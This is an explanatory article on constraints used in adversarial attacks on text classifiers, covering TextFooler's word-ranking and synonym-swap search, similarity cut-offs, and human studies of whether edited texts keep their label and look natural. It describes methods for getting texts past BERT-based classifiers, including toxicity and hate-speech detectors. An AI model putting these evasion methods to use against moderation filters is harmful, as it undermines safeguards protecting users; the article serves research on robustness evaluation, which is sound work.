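# Constraints on adversarial text: similarity cut-offs, spelling and grammar checks, and protected tokens

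## Why a changed label does not prove a successful attack

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or a positive or negative film review. Companies use classifiers to filter mail, moderate posts and sort customer messages, and researchers test them by attacking them. In an attack, a second program edits a text that the classifier labels correctly, looking for a version that the classifier labels differently. The edit is a *perturbation*, and the change in the classifier's label is a *label flip*. The *gold label* is the label that competent human readers would give.

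A changed prediction shows that a classifier made a mistake only if the text's correct label is still the same. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the software library of the same name, gives an example. A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "perfect" was replaced with "spotless", it rated the phrase negative with 100% confidence. Any reader would still call the phrase praise, so the second rating is wrong.

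An attack that changes the correct label of a text can look the same in a results table as one that fools the classifier. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a review that called a film "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride". An attack changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". The classifier's output went from positive to negative, which was correct because the edited review was negative. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) had already noted that an adversarial example loses its purpose if the correct output changes along with the model's output. Few of the attacks it reviewed took this into account.

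Edits that change the classifier's label often change the correct label too. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-swapping attacks with default settings against sentiment classifiers that used DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The attacks produced 25,283 examples that counted as successes. The researchers then asked 378 adults to label a sample as positive or negative. Readers gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the originals. Because readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unedited texts, the edits account for only about 17 points of the 28% disagreement. The results varied widely by attack. Readers matched the label 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 87.5% of the time for IGA.

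### The attack as a search under constraints

Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for an original text that $F$ labels correctly, and $x'$ for an edited version. In the definition that Morris and colleagues proposed, the attacker searches for an $x'$ such that

$$G(F, x') \text{ is true, and } C_i(x, x') \text{ is true for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

$G$ is the goal. An untargeted attack meets it when $F(x')$ is any wrong label, while a targeted attack meets it only when $F(x')$ is the label the attacker chose in advance. Each $C_i$ is a *constraint*, a yes-or-no test that the edited text must pass. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) uses the same scheme to attack toxicity detectors.

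The formula does not include the gold label of $x'$, since $G$ depends on the classifier alone and each $C_i$ compares two texts. The constraints stand in for human readers, because having people check every candidate would be slow and expensive. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the much-copied attack TextFooler, shows how much this substitution can leave out. It says that people must still give the same answer, the meaning must stay the same and the language must be fluent, but its formal definition requires only a label flip and a minimum score on one similarity function. An edited text is a *valid adversarial example* if it flips the label, keeps the gold label and meets the requirements of the stated attack setting. Passing every $C_i$ is evidence, sometimes weak, that an edited text is valid.

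The main result reported is usually the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked texts for which the search finds an edit that changes the label and satisfies the constraints. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The success rate excludes texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so it is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 86.6%.

Since the definition includes "the constraints in force", two success rates are comparable only if the constraints match. TextFooler's published rate was higher than that of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, which suggested a better search method. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on film reviews under TextFooler's own constraints, and the order reversed: GeneticAttack's method succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. The apparent progress had come from laxer tests. (Stricter limits brought both rates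 down steeply.)

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) still uses TextFooler to attack hate-speech detectors, and rightly reports quality measures alongside the success rate. Against Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google, TextFooler succeeded on 91.7% of texts and a paraphrasing attack on 84.2%. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, TextFooler's texts averaged 0.878 and the paraphrases 0.454. Either the paraphrases lost much of the original meaning or they merely used different words, and the success rate does not show which.

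### How the search runs

An invented message makes the procedure easier to follow. A rail company uses a classifier to sort its incoming posts into complaints, questions and praise, and a passenger writes:

> @NorthlineRail the 07:42 to Reading was late again, see the board: northline.example/b42 #NorthlineWatch

The gold label is "complaint". TextFooler would attack this message as follows.

1. Rank the words by influence. The program deletes each word $w$ in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$ falls: $I_w = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w})$. If the deletion alone flips the label, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label. Here "late" would probably come first.
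2. Propose replacements. The program skips stop words such as "the", then looks up the 50 nearest neighbours of the top-ranked word in a table of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
3. Discard candidates that fail a constraint. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the old word, and the whole edited sentence must score above a similarity cut-off.
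4. Query the classifier with each survivor. If any of them flips the label, the program returns the flipping candidate whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stops.
5. Repeat. If nothing flips, the program keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word on the list. When the list runs out, the attack on that text has failed.

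Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT took an average of 166 queries per film review of about 20 words, and 4,403 per news article of about 885 words.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) catalogues alternatives to most of the steps. An attacker who can see inside the model can rank words by gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to each word. Some attacks replace the word with a mask or an "unknown word" symbol instead of deleting it. Genetic algorithms evolve a population of edited texts instead of working through the words in a fixed order.

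The source of the replacement words seems to matter a lot for validity. Four of the nine attacks in the 2023 reader study produced texts that people labelled about as accurately as the originals. All four take their replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. The two attacks whose texts people labelled with near-chance accuracy both use a language model that predicts a hidden word from its context. A word can fit the context without being a synonym, as "dull" and "thrilling" both do in a film review. The nine attacks also differ in their constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement source.

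A recent attack, *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), nearly reverses this procedure. It assumes that the classifier returns only a label, without a confidence score, so the program cannot rank words at the start. The program swaps in random synonyms until the label flips, restores some of the original words, and then tries other synonyms at the remaining positions. It counts how often each position is involved in a flip and uses the counts to measure influence. It also combines similarity, the share of changed words, new grammar errors and fluency into one weighted sum, which it uses, with some randomness, to accept or reject candidates. None of the four is a pass-or-fail constraint, because a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another.

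### Before the edit, at each step, after the search

Some constraints, which the TextAttack library calls pre-transformation constraints, apply before any edit and determine which words the program may change. They can exclude stop words, very short words, words that the search has already changed, and any phrase on a list that the user supplies. They require no queries. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, make the same distinction formally. Pre-transformation constraints define a set $\mathcal{A}$ of acceptable texts, and a distance constraint then admits only members of $\mathcal{A}$ within some $\epsilon$ of the original. They count a rule that replacements must be synonyms as a pre-transformation constraint, whereas TextAttack treats the choice of replacements as a separate component, so the definition varies slightly between authors.

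Other constraints compare each candidate with a reference text at each step. TextAttack's *Constraints API Reference* describes a switch for choosing either the original or the most recent edited version as that reference. The choice matters when an attack changes several words. If each version only has to resemble the one before it, ten small changes can add up to a large one that no single comparison detects. The TextFooler paper is ambiguous about which text it uses. Its prose describes a comparison with the source text, but the filtering line in its pseudocode compares the candidate with the current edited version.

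Other checks apply only to finished texts, such as human studies and the measures *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses to evaluate its output, which are similarity to the original, fluency and the number of added grammar errors. If a candidate fails a constraint during the search, the program tries another. A check on the finished text comes after the program has stopped at the first candidate that changed the label, even though a later candidate may have been better. Filtering afterwards can therefore understate what an attack can do. If the researcher reports the quality scores but leaves the success rate unchanged, the rate overstates the attack's success because it includes texts that should not count.

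### Four categories, and a requirement without a settled name

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four categories, which they illustrate with edits to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

*Semantics* requires the text to keep its meaning. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" fails this test, even though it replaces only one word and the line remains grammatical. *Grammaticality* restricts grammatical errors, so "Shall I compares thee" fails even though its meaning is clear. *Overlap* limits how much the characters of the two texts may differ, and a line containing "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" would exceed most limits. *Non-suspicion* requires the text to look as if nobody has tampered with it. "Am I gonna compare thee" has the right meaning and passable grammar, but "gonna" is first recorded in 1806, so a reader who knows the sonnets will suspect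 a change.

Different kinds of attack aim to satisfy different subsets of the four constraints, which are semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. Synonym swaps are supposed to satisfy all four, while attacks that misspell words drop grammaticality and free paraphrases drop overlap. Some constraints are also harder to automate than others. The TextAttack documentation lists the first three as constraint types, along with pre-transformation constraints, but does not list non-suspicion. Testing non-suspicion usually means showing people a shuffled mix of real and edited texts and asking which are which. When Morris and colleagues did this with film reviews edited by TextFooler, the judges were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

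None of the four categories covers whether a text still works when somebody uses it. A link has to open, a mention has to reach the right account, and a phone number has to ring. The literature has no settled name for the requirement that the edited text still do what the original did, but *functional equivalence* is a serviceable one. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) comes closest to a formal version, with a suite of automated tests that the altered object must pass. It calls the property "preserved semantics", which can be confusing for text, because an address with one wrong letter can look the same to a reader and still not work. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi et al., 2022) refers to immutable features and domain constraints, and work on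 spam and malware uses the term "payload". For text, the simplest way to meet the requirement is to use *protected spans*, stretches such as URLs or names that the attack may not alter.

### The attack setting decides which constraints apply

No attacker needs to satisfy every constraint researchers can think of. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which the four categories come from, examines what real attackers have to preserve. In one of its examples, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping or a large added border as long as they can watch the fight. Morris and colleagues give a similar example for text, an illegally distributed PDF whose readers know that someone has altered it and do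 not care as long as the content is intact. The attacker in that case has to satisfy the semantics constraint but not the non-suspicion constraint.

A phishing email is different because its reader is the target. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that awkward vocabulary exposes such an email, and their participants marked 60.3% of the edited texts they saw as computer-altered. Detection at that rate would ruin a phishing campaign but would hardly matter to the pirate. However, the phisher has no reason to stay close to any particular original and can use any wording that looks normal, as long as the link works. Gilmer and colleagues similarly treat spam and malware as inputs that an attacker may build from scratch around a payload. A test of the form $C_i(x, x')$ fits such attackers badly because it assumes a fixed original $x$ that they cannot choose.

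Whether an attack needs correct grammar also depends on the setting. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct sentences. Roth and colleagues mention attacks that deliberately imitate non-native writers, for which a grammar check would make no sense. Errors that look suspicious in an academic paper may look normal in a kindergartner's homework. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) collected Facebook posts that users had altered to avoid an engagement-bait classifier while keeping them readable for people, so real users do choose to misspell words visibly as a tactic.

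The strictest constraint would require the attacker's change to be completely undetectable. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real system where this requirement would apply and found no compelling example. It hardly applies to text, because anyone who compares two different strings can tell them apart. In practice, it is still difficult to specify the right constraints for a given case, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes defining a valid threat model for text as a great challenge.

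### One complaint, six broken requirements

Suppose the rail company's testers attack the classifier to find out whether a harmless rewording could send a complaint to the wrong queue. For this test, the edited post must remain a complaint about the same train, look like something a passenger would write, and still work as a post. Each edit below mainly breaks one of these requirements.

| Requirement | Edit | What goes wrong |
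|---|---|---|
| Gold label | "late" → "punctual" | The post is now praise, so an answer of "praise" would be correct |
| Semantics | "07:42" → "07:24" | It is still a complaint, but about another train |
| Grammaticality | "was late" → "were late" | The verb no longer agrees with its subject |
| Overlap | "late again" → "l8tte agaaain" | Four character edits, too many under a limit of, say, two |
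| Non-suspicion | "late" → "unpunctual" | Correct and close in meaning, but passengers do not write like that |
| Functional equivalence | "@NorthlineRail" → "@NorthIineRail" | A capital I replaces the l, and the post reaches another account or none |

The edit to the mention changes a single character, so it would pass the overlap limit, and most readers would not notice it. Small edits also break the link and the hashtag. Changing "b42" to "b24" opens the wrong page, and misspelling the tag removes the post from the feed that other passengers follow. "Reading" is a town in England, but a program that uses a synonym list may treat it as a verb and change the train's destination to "Perusing".

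Some rows of the table don't matter for a different attacker. A user who wants to get abuse past the company's filter can accept "l8tte agaaain" and bad grammar, because the staff will still understand the message. But the mention has to be exact, or the staff will never receive the message.

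## Same meaning, same label and similar wording

Changing "07:42" to "07:24" in the passenger's complaint keeps the wording similar and the gold label the same, but changes the meaning. Papers on text attacks often fail to separate similar wording, same label and same meaning. They measure whichever is convenient and draw conclusions about the others.

Two texts are *semantically equivalent* if they have the same meaning. Whether they share a gold label depends on the task. They have similar wording if they share most of their words or characters. A program can count this overlap without understanding either text.

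Two texts can have one of these relations without having another. In the table below, the swap of "why" for "wherefore" comes from Morris and colleagues. The soundtrack pair comes from *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a shared task on misinformation, and the swap of "amateurish" for "enthusiastic" comes from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts. The other examples are invented.

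| Holds | Fails | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Same label | "Why do you weep?" / "Wherefore do you weep?" (task: Modern or Early Modern English) |
| Same label | Same meaning | "A touching film about a widow who restores a lighthouse" / "A touching film about a boxer who adopts a dog" (task: sentiment) |
| Similar wording | Same meaning | "Grease did not have a soundtrack" / "Grease did include a soundtrack" |
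| Same meaning | Similar wording | "Nobody liked the ending" / "The conclusion pleased no one" |
| Similar wording | Same label | "An amateurish production" / "An enthusiastic production" (task: sentiment) |
| Same label | Similar wording | "Two hours I will never get back" / "The jokes are stale and the lead can't act" (task: sentiment) |

### From meaning to label

Most attacks check meaning because their designers want to keep the label. The reasoning has two premises:

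1. The edited text means the same as the original.
2. In this task, the gold label depends only on what a text means.

If both premises are true, the two texts must have the same gold label. Premise 2 is that $g(x) = h(m(x))$ for some rule $h$, where $m(x)$ is the meaning of a text $x$ and $g(x)$ is its gold label. So if $m(x') = m(x)$, then $g(x') = g(x)$. The argument is valid, but either premise can be false.

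Premise 2 fails whenever the task is to classify texts by their wording, as in identifying authors, dialects, reading levels or degrees of formality. Morris and colleagues treat the dating of English as an exception to a rule that usually holds, but these tasks are exceptions too. In language identification, a perfect translation keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The premise is safest for topic labels, since a faithful paraphrase of a football report is still about football.

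For sentiment and toxicity, whether premise 2 holds depends on what counts as meaning. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same behaviour. If meaning covers only the facts, swapping one word for the other preserves it but can turn praise into criticism, so premise 2 fails. If meaning includes the writer's attitude, premise 2 holds, but premise 1 becomes harder to satisfy because a replacement word must also match in tone.

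Premise 1 is seldom exactly true. Automatic checks can show at best that two texts are close in meaning, so the argument must also assume that a small change in meaning never changes the label. This assumption fails for texts near the border between two categories. It also fails in natural language inference, where the label records whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" follows from "A man on a stage is playing a guitar", but it no longer follows if "guitar" in the longer sentence is changed to "instrument", even though the edit removes very little meaning.

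### Is an unchanged label enough?

In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) designed an attack to preserve the label. They count an example as valid if the classifier answers wrongly while people still give the original answer. There is a good case for this definition, because an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. If a rave review of a film about a lighthouse is edited to be about a boxer, it is still positive, and a classifier that calls it negative has made a mistake. Requiring the two texts to have the same meaning would exclude that example.

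Their attack replaces whole phrases and uses a label filter in place of the usual similarity check. A language model, RoBERTa, trained further on texts marked with their class, estimates how likely a new phrase $b$ would be at that point in a text of each class. With $y$ for the original label and $L$ for the likelihood, the filter computes

$$R(x, b, y) = \frac{L(x, b, y)}{\max_{\tilde{y} \neq y} L(x, b, \tilde{y})}$$

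and accepts the phrase if $R$ is at least 1, meaning that the phrase is at least as likely in the original class as in any other. In a positive review, "gripping" should pass as a replacement for "riveting" and "baffling" should not. Lei and colleagues report that people found the original label intact more often than with the rival attacks. One likely weakness is that the filter learns from the same kind of data as the classifier. If "spotless" happens to be more common in negative reviews, the classifier may misread it, and the filter may block it for the same reason, so the attack would miss a genuine error.

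An attack also needs a limit on how much the text changes. If the label only had to stay the same, a program could replace a positive review with any other positive review that the classifier gets wrong. The BERT model in the TextFooler experiments misclassified 14% of short film reviews before any attack, so the success rate would approach 100% and show only that the classifier was imperfect. Lei and colleagues avoid this by editing limited phrases and allowing each replacement at most three extra tokens (words or pieces of words).

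One reason to require full equivalence is that senders want their message to get through intact. A passenger whose post names the wrong train has not conveyed the right information, even if the post reaches the complaints queue. Testing for the same meaning is also more practical than testing for the same gold label. It needs no knowledge of the categories, whereas an automatic test of the label is itself a classifier for the task, and if a reliable one existed, the company would use it.

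An unchanged label and some limit on the distance from the original seem sufficient for counting a classifier's mistakes. An attack meant to imitate a person with something to say must also keep any information the reader will act on.

### What the judges are asked

Many studies ask people whether the original and edited texts are "similar". Morris and colleagues argue that this makes word-swapping attacks look better than they are, because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed a reviewer's praise for a cast's "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". The sentence kept 21 of its 28 words, so a person could reasonably call the two versions similar even though the meaning changed.

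Judges saw both texts side by side in random order, with the differing characters highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The paper proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Judges often disagreed, and on average only about half chose the most popular answer. The paper gives no figures comparing the two wordings on the same texts, so it supports its claim about the effect of "similar" only by argument.

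*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) provides some indirect support. Volunteers rated the similarity of its edited texts to the originals at an average of 0.86 out of 1 for news articles and 0.89 for inference problems. Their labels for the edited texts matched the gold label 77% and 84% of the time, respectively. An average rating and a share of matching labels are not directly comparable, and some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement with the dataset. Still, a similarity score of 0.86 would not lead a reader to expect that nearly a quarter of the news labels failed to match. The paper presents the label figures as a sign that people cannot perceive the edits, but asking people to label a text does not test whether they notice edits.

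Similarity ratings need a reference point. For *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers also rated pairs of identical texts, which shows what score to expect when nothing has changed. The paper suggests that workers found it harder to recognise identical pairs of long film reviews than identical pairs of shorter news articles.

The question that raters are asked can affect a study's main result. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts a pair as similar if its average rating is at least 2.5, and uses these judgements to estimate a "real" attack success rate. A stricter question would probably lower that rate without any change to the attack. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found the label intact in 59% of its own attack's texts and 50% of a rival's,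 and warns that such rates depend on the instructions, the strictness of the judges and the dataset. It is therefore safer to compare rates within one study than between studies.

Judges who see only the edited text are in the same position as its eventual readers, so they are well placed to assess its label, its clarity and any signs of tampering. The workers who checked labels for TCAB saw only the edited text, and *TCAB* calls label preservation "a narrow aspect of total semantic preservation". Judges need the original to tell whether the meaning has changed, because someone who sees only "07:24" can't know that the passenger wrote "07:42".

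Showing a judge the original beside the altered text exposes the change, but it also gives the judge help that ordinary readers lack. "Surprisingly sappy motorbike" is baffling by itself, but a judge who also sees "surprisingly romantic ride" can at least tell that "motorbike" replaced "ride".

### 378 readers and nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues used both arrangements in their 2023 study. Participants assessed over 3,000 original and edited texts of at most 50 words, drawn from three sets of English reviews (IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp). In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five edited texts and five unrelated originals, one at a time. They labelled each text, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. In the second part, they saw four more edited texts, were told how many words the attack had changed in each,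 and tried to pick out those words. In the third part, they saw the same four texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, from 1 (no), 2 (somehow) and 3 (almost) to 4 (yes).

| Attack | Label matched (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.70 | 55.9 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 | 68.5 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 63.9 |
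| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 65.5 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 2.09 | 63.9 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 2.58 | 59.1 |
| All edited texts | 71.9 | 2.11 | 60.3 |
| Originals | 88.8 | – | 21.4 |

In this study, a text is *valid* if the reader's label matches the dataset's. Validity was not significantly related to the share of words the attack changed or to the reader's level of English. It is also a weak measure of full equivalence in meaning. Readers labelled the texts from Kuleshov's attack almost as accurately as the originals, but rated their meaning as only "somehow" preserved. No attack reached an average meaning rating of 3.

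*Naturalness* is the impression that a person wrote the text, and an attack can score well on it but poorly on validity. BAE's texts drew less suspicion than those of any other attack except FGA, but BAE tied with CLARE for the lowest validity. Suspicion was closely linked to clarity. Participants judged 86.8% of the least clear edited texts to be computer-altered, compared with 25.5% of the clearest.

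Participants found 45.28% of the altered words when they did not know how many there were, counting only texts they had already judged altered. They found 52.38% when they knew the number. Later accounts quote one figure or the other, and each is correct for its own task. The second figure should be compared with random picking, which would have found a little under a quarter of the altered words, because the published distribution of edit sizes implies that the attacks had changed about that share of the words in those texts on average.

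The paper's conclusion that perceived grammar errors do not explain suspicion is doubtful, because it may have reversed the answers to its grammar question. It reports that participants suspected texts with grammar errors *less* often (44.6%) than texts without them (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the paper counted "yes" as "errors exist", participants in fact suspected texts with errors more often, as one would expect. The nine attacks' scores also suggest a reversal, because those for "errors exist" and for errors added to the original have a correlation of −0.91, when the two should rise together.

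The study covers only sentiment in English. It also sampled small and large edits about equally, so its averages may differ from those for the texts an attack would normally produce.

### Suspicion by degrees

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras measured how sure people were that a text had been altered, which a yes-or-no question would not show. They attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with GeneticAttack, TextFooler, BAE and Pruthi, which introduces typing errors. Crowd workers rated 3,015 sentences, one at a time and without the originals, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text, with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Four in five sentences were edited, but the instructions did not mention the proportion.

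The originals averaged 2.05 for suspiciousness and the edited sentences 2.42. Sentences edited by Pruthi (2.55) and BAE (2.68) were clearly more suspicious than the originals, while the differences for GeneticAttack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24) narrowly missed statistical significance. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found BAE less suspicious than TextFooler, and Tonni and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal.

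The share of texts counted as "suspicious" depends on the cut-off. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, 27% of the edited sentences were suspicious, and if everything above 1 counts, 71% were. Tonni and colleagues point out that the broader definition brings their result closer to the 60.3% of the 2023 study, but under that definition 61% of the untouched originals were suspicious too. Under either definition, the suspicious share was 10 percentage points higher for edited sentences than for originals, compared with 39 points in the 2023 study, so the two studies differ considerably on how visible the edits are.

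Agreement between judges was weak. For 315 sentences with three ratings each, the researchers measured how far the ratings lay from their median (the middle value), on average:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3} |\tilde{k}_i - k_i^c|$$

Here $k_i^c$ is judge $c$'s rating of sentence $i$ and $\tilde{k}_i$ is the median. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1. Perfect agreement scores 0 and the worst possible disagreement scores 1.33. The average was 0.61, which Tonni and colleagues describe as a little under halfway. A comparison with chance is more useful. If each sentence's three ratings were drawn at random from the study's overall distribution, the average score would be about 0.70 and all three ratings would match on about 25 of the 315 sentences. The judges agreed completely on 43. Averages over hundreds of sentences can still be informative, but one person's rating of one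 sentence is very weak evidence.

The instructions also affected workers' suspicion. In a smaller survey, the researchers told workers that a computer had altered most of the sentences. The order of the attacks by average suspicion barely changed, but the average for original sentences rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same as the average for edited sentences in the main survey.

Tonni and colleagues also trained a model to predict suspicion and used it as an extra constraint on TextFooler. For 23 selected sentences, judges saw the versions edited with and without this constraint side by side and were asked which one a person had written. Most judges chose the constrained version in 18 of the 23 pairs. When judges rated the sentences separately, the average rating fell from 2.61 without the constraint to 2.26 with it.

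Standard measures of similarity to the original barely predicted how suspicious people found the edited sentences. Tonni and colleagues tested eleven measures, including counts of shared word sequences and scores from language models, and their correlations with the human ratings ranged from −0.14 to 0.02. Noise in the ratings may have weakened these correlations, as may the narrow range of similarity scores, since most edited sentences were close to their originals.

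## How sentence-embedding similarity is used as a limit

Attack programs usually test whether an edit keeps the text's meaning by comparing sentence embeddings. A *sentence embedding* is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model called an *encoder* produces from a text. The program computes a similarity score between the embeddings of the original and edited texts, and rejects the edit if the score is too low.

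### From a text to a yes or no

TextFooler and many later attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a 2018 Google model that turns any text into 512 numbers. A typical check works as follows.

1. The encoder splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each.
2. In most encoders, a neural network adjusts these vectors to their context, so that "late" gets different numbers in "late again" and "my late uncle".
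3. The encoder merges the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging them.
4. The program obtains a vector for the edited text in the same way and computes the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the two.
5. It accepts the edit if the score reaches the cut-off.

For embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

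Suppose an encoder used two numbers instead of 512 and gave the passenger's complaint the embedding (4, 3). Replacing "late" with "delayed" produces (3, 4), and replacing it with "deceased" produces (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the first edit scores (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96 and the second scores (4×5 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.80. With a cut-off of 0.878, the program accepts "delayed" and rejects "deceased". The score depends only on the vectors' directions, so (8, 6) would score 1 against (4, 3).

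Real encoders often fail to separate good edits from bad ones this neatly, and negation is a well-known example. The similarity check still blocks some poor replacements. In one film review that Jin and colleagues attacked, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the check and to "melrose mise" without it.

### One angle, three scales

*Angular similarity* describes the same angle on a different scale:

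$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\cos\theta)}{\pi}.$$

Angular similarity falls at a steady rate as the angle between two embeddings grows, whereas cosine similarity hardly changes at first and then drops faster. An angle of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) gives a cosine similarity of 0.878 and an angular similarity of 0.841.

This conversion explains the 0.84 commonly quoted for TextFooler. The TextFooler paper calls its cut-off $\epsilon$ and gives it no value. The released program scored pairs of texts as $1 - \theta$, without dividing the angle $\theta$ by π. When a GitHub user asked why it didn't use the plain cosine, the reply was that the formula came from USE's official code. The cut-off was 0.5, so the program accepted angles of up to 0.5 radians. TextAttack's version of the attack restores the division by π and sets the cut-off to 1 − 0.5/π = 0.840845057. The 0.84 is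 therefore an angular similarity, equivalent to a cosine of 0.878.

| Angle in radians | 1 − θ | Angular similarity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.936 | 0.980 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.905 | 0.955 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| 0.628 | 0.372 | 0.800 | 0.809 |

A researcher who enters TextFooler's angular similarity cut-off of 0.841 as a cosine similarity accepts angles up to 0.572 radians, 14% wider than TextFooler allows. This mistake is easy to make because TextAttack's overview of attacks describes TextFooler's check as cosine similarity, although the code sets it to angular. The library's general class for sentence encoders defaults to cosine similarity and its USE class to angular similarity, both with a cut-off of 0.8. At 0.8 the two measures allow nearly the same angle, so someone who tries only the defaults may not notice the difference.

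The library's figure has also changed. In the first version of the TextAttack paper, from April 2020, Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler's angular cut-off as 0.904458599, which corresponds to an angle of 0.3 radians with π rounded to 3.14. This is much stricter than 0.5 radians, so results from early and later versions of the library may not be comparable, even though both call the attack TextFooler.

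### The encoder

A cut-off is meaningful only for the encoder it was chosen for. If one encoder scores most pairs of English sentences above 0.9 and another scores unrelated pairs at about 0.2, a cut-off of 0.878 blocks almost nothing with the first and a great deal with the second.

USE was trained on several tasks, including predicting neighbouring sentences and matching conversational remarks with their replies. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, point out that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words, which is the ability an attack needs. One alternative they list, used in the 2021 attack A2T, is a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity. TextAttack also offers InferSent and Sentence-BERT, and its example attack on Chinese text uses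 a multilingual version of USE with a cosine cut-off of 0.9.

Newer embedding models, many of them adapted from large language models, can replace older encoders in the program because the later steps require only a vector, but they need new cut-offs. A better score on general similarity tests doesn't guarantee that a model will detect one wrong word. Chiang and Lee found that other encoders behaved much like USE, and recommended trying models designed to detect small differences, such as DiffCSE from 2022.

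In Jin and colleagues' classification experiments with TextFooler, average USE similarity fell almost linearly as the share of changed words rose (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). They concluded that both numbers are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But the USE score may largely reflect how many words changed, in which case it adds little to a plain limit on edits. The fit uses averages, however, so individual texts' scores may vary more.

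### The whole text or a window

One new word barely changes the embedding of a 215-word review, so many attacks encode only a *window* around the edited word. In TextAttack's version of TextFooler, the window is 15 words long, normally the edited word and seven words on each side. A swap then affects the similarity score about as much in a long review as in a short one. Chiang and Lee confirmed that scores are higher when the encoder processes the whole text.

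Edits that are far apart never fall in the same window, so no single comparison covers all the changes to a long text. With TextFooler's settings, TextAttack's code also gives any text shorter than the window a score of 1 without running the encoder. For example, "The train was late again" would pass this check whatever word replaced "late", and only the other constraints could block the edit.

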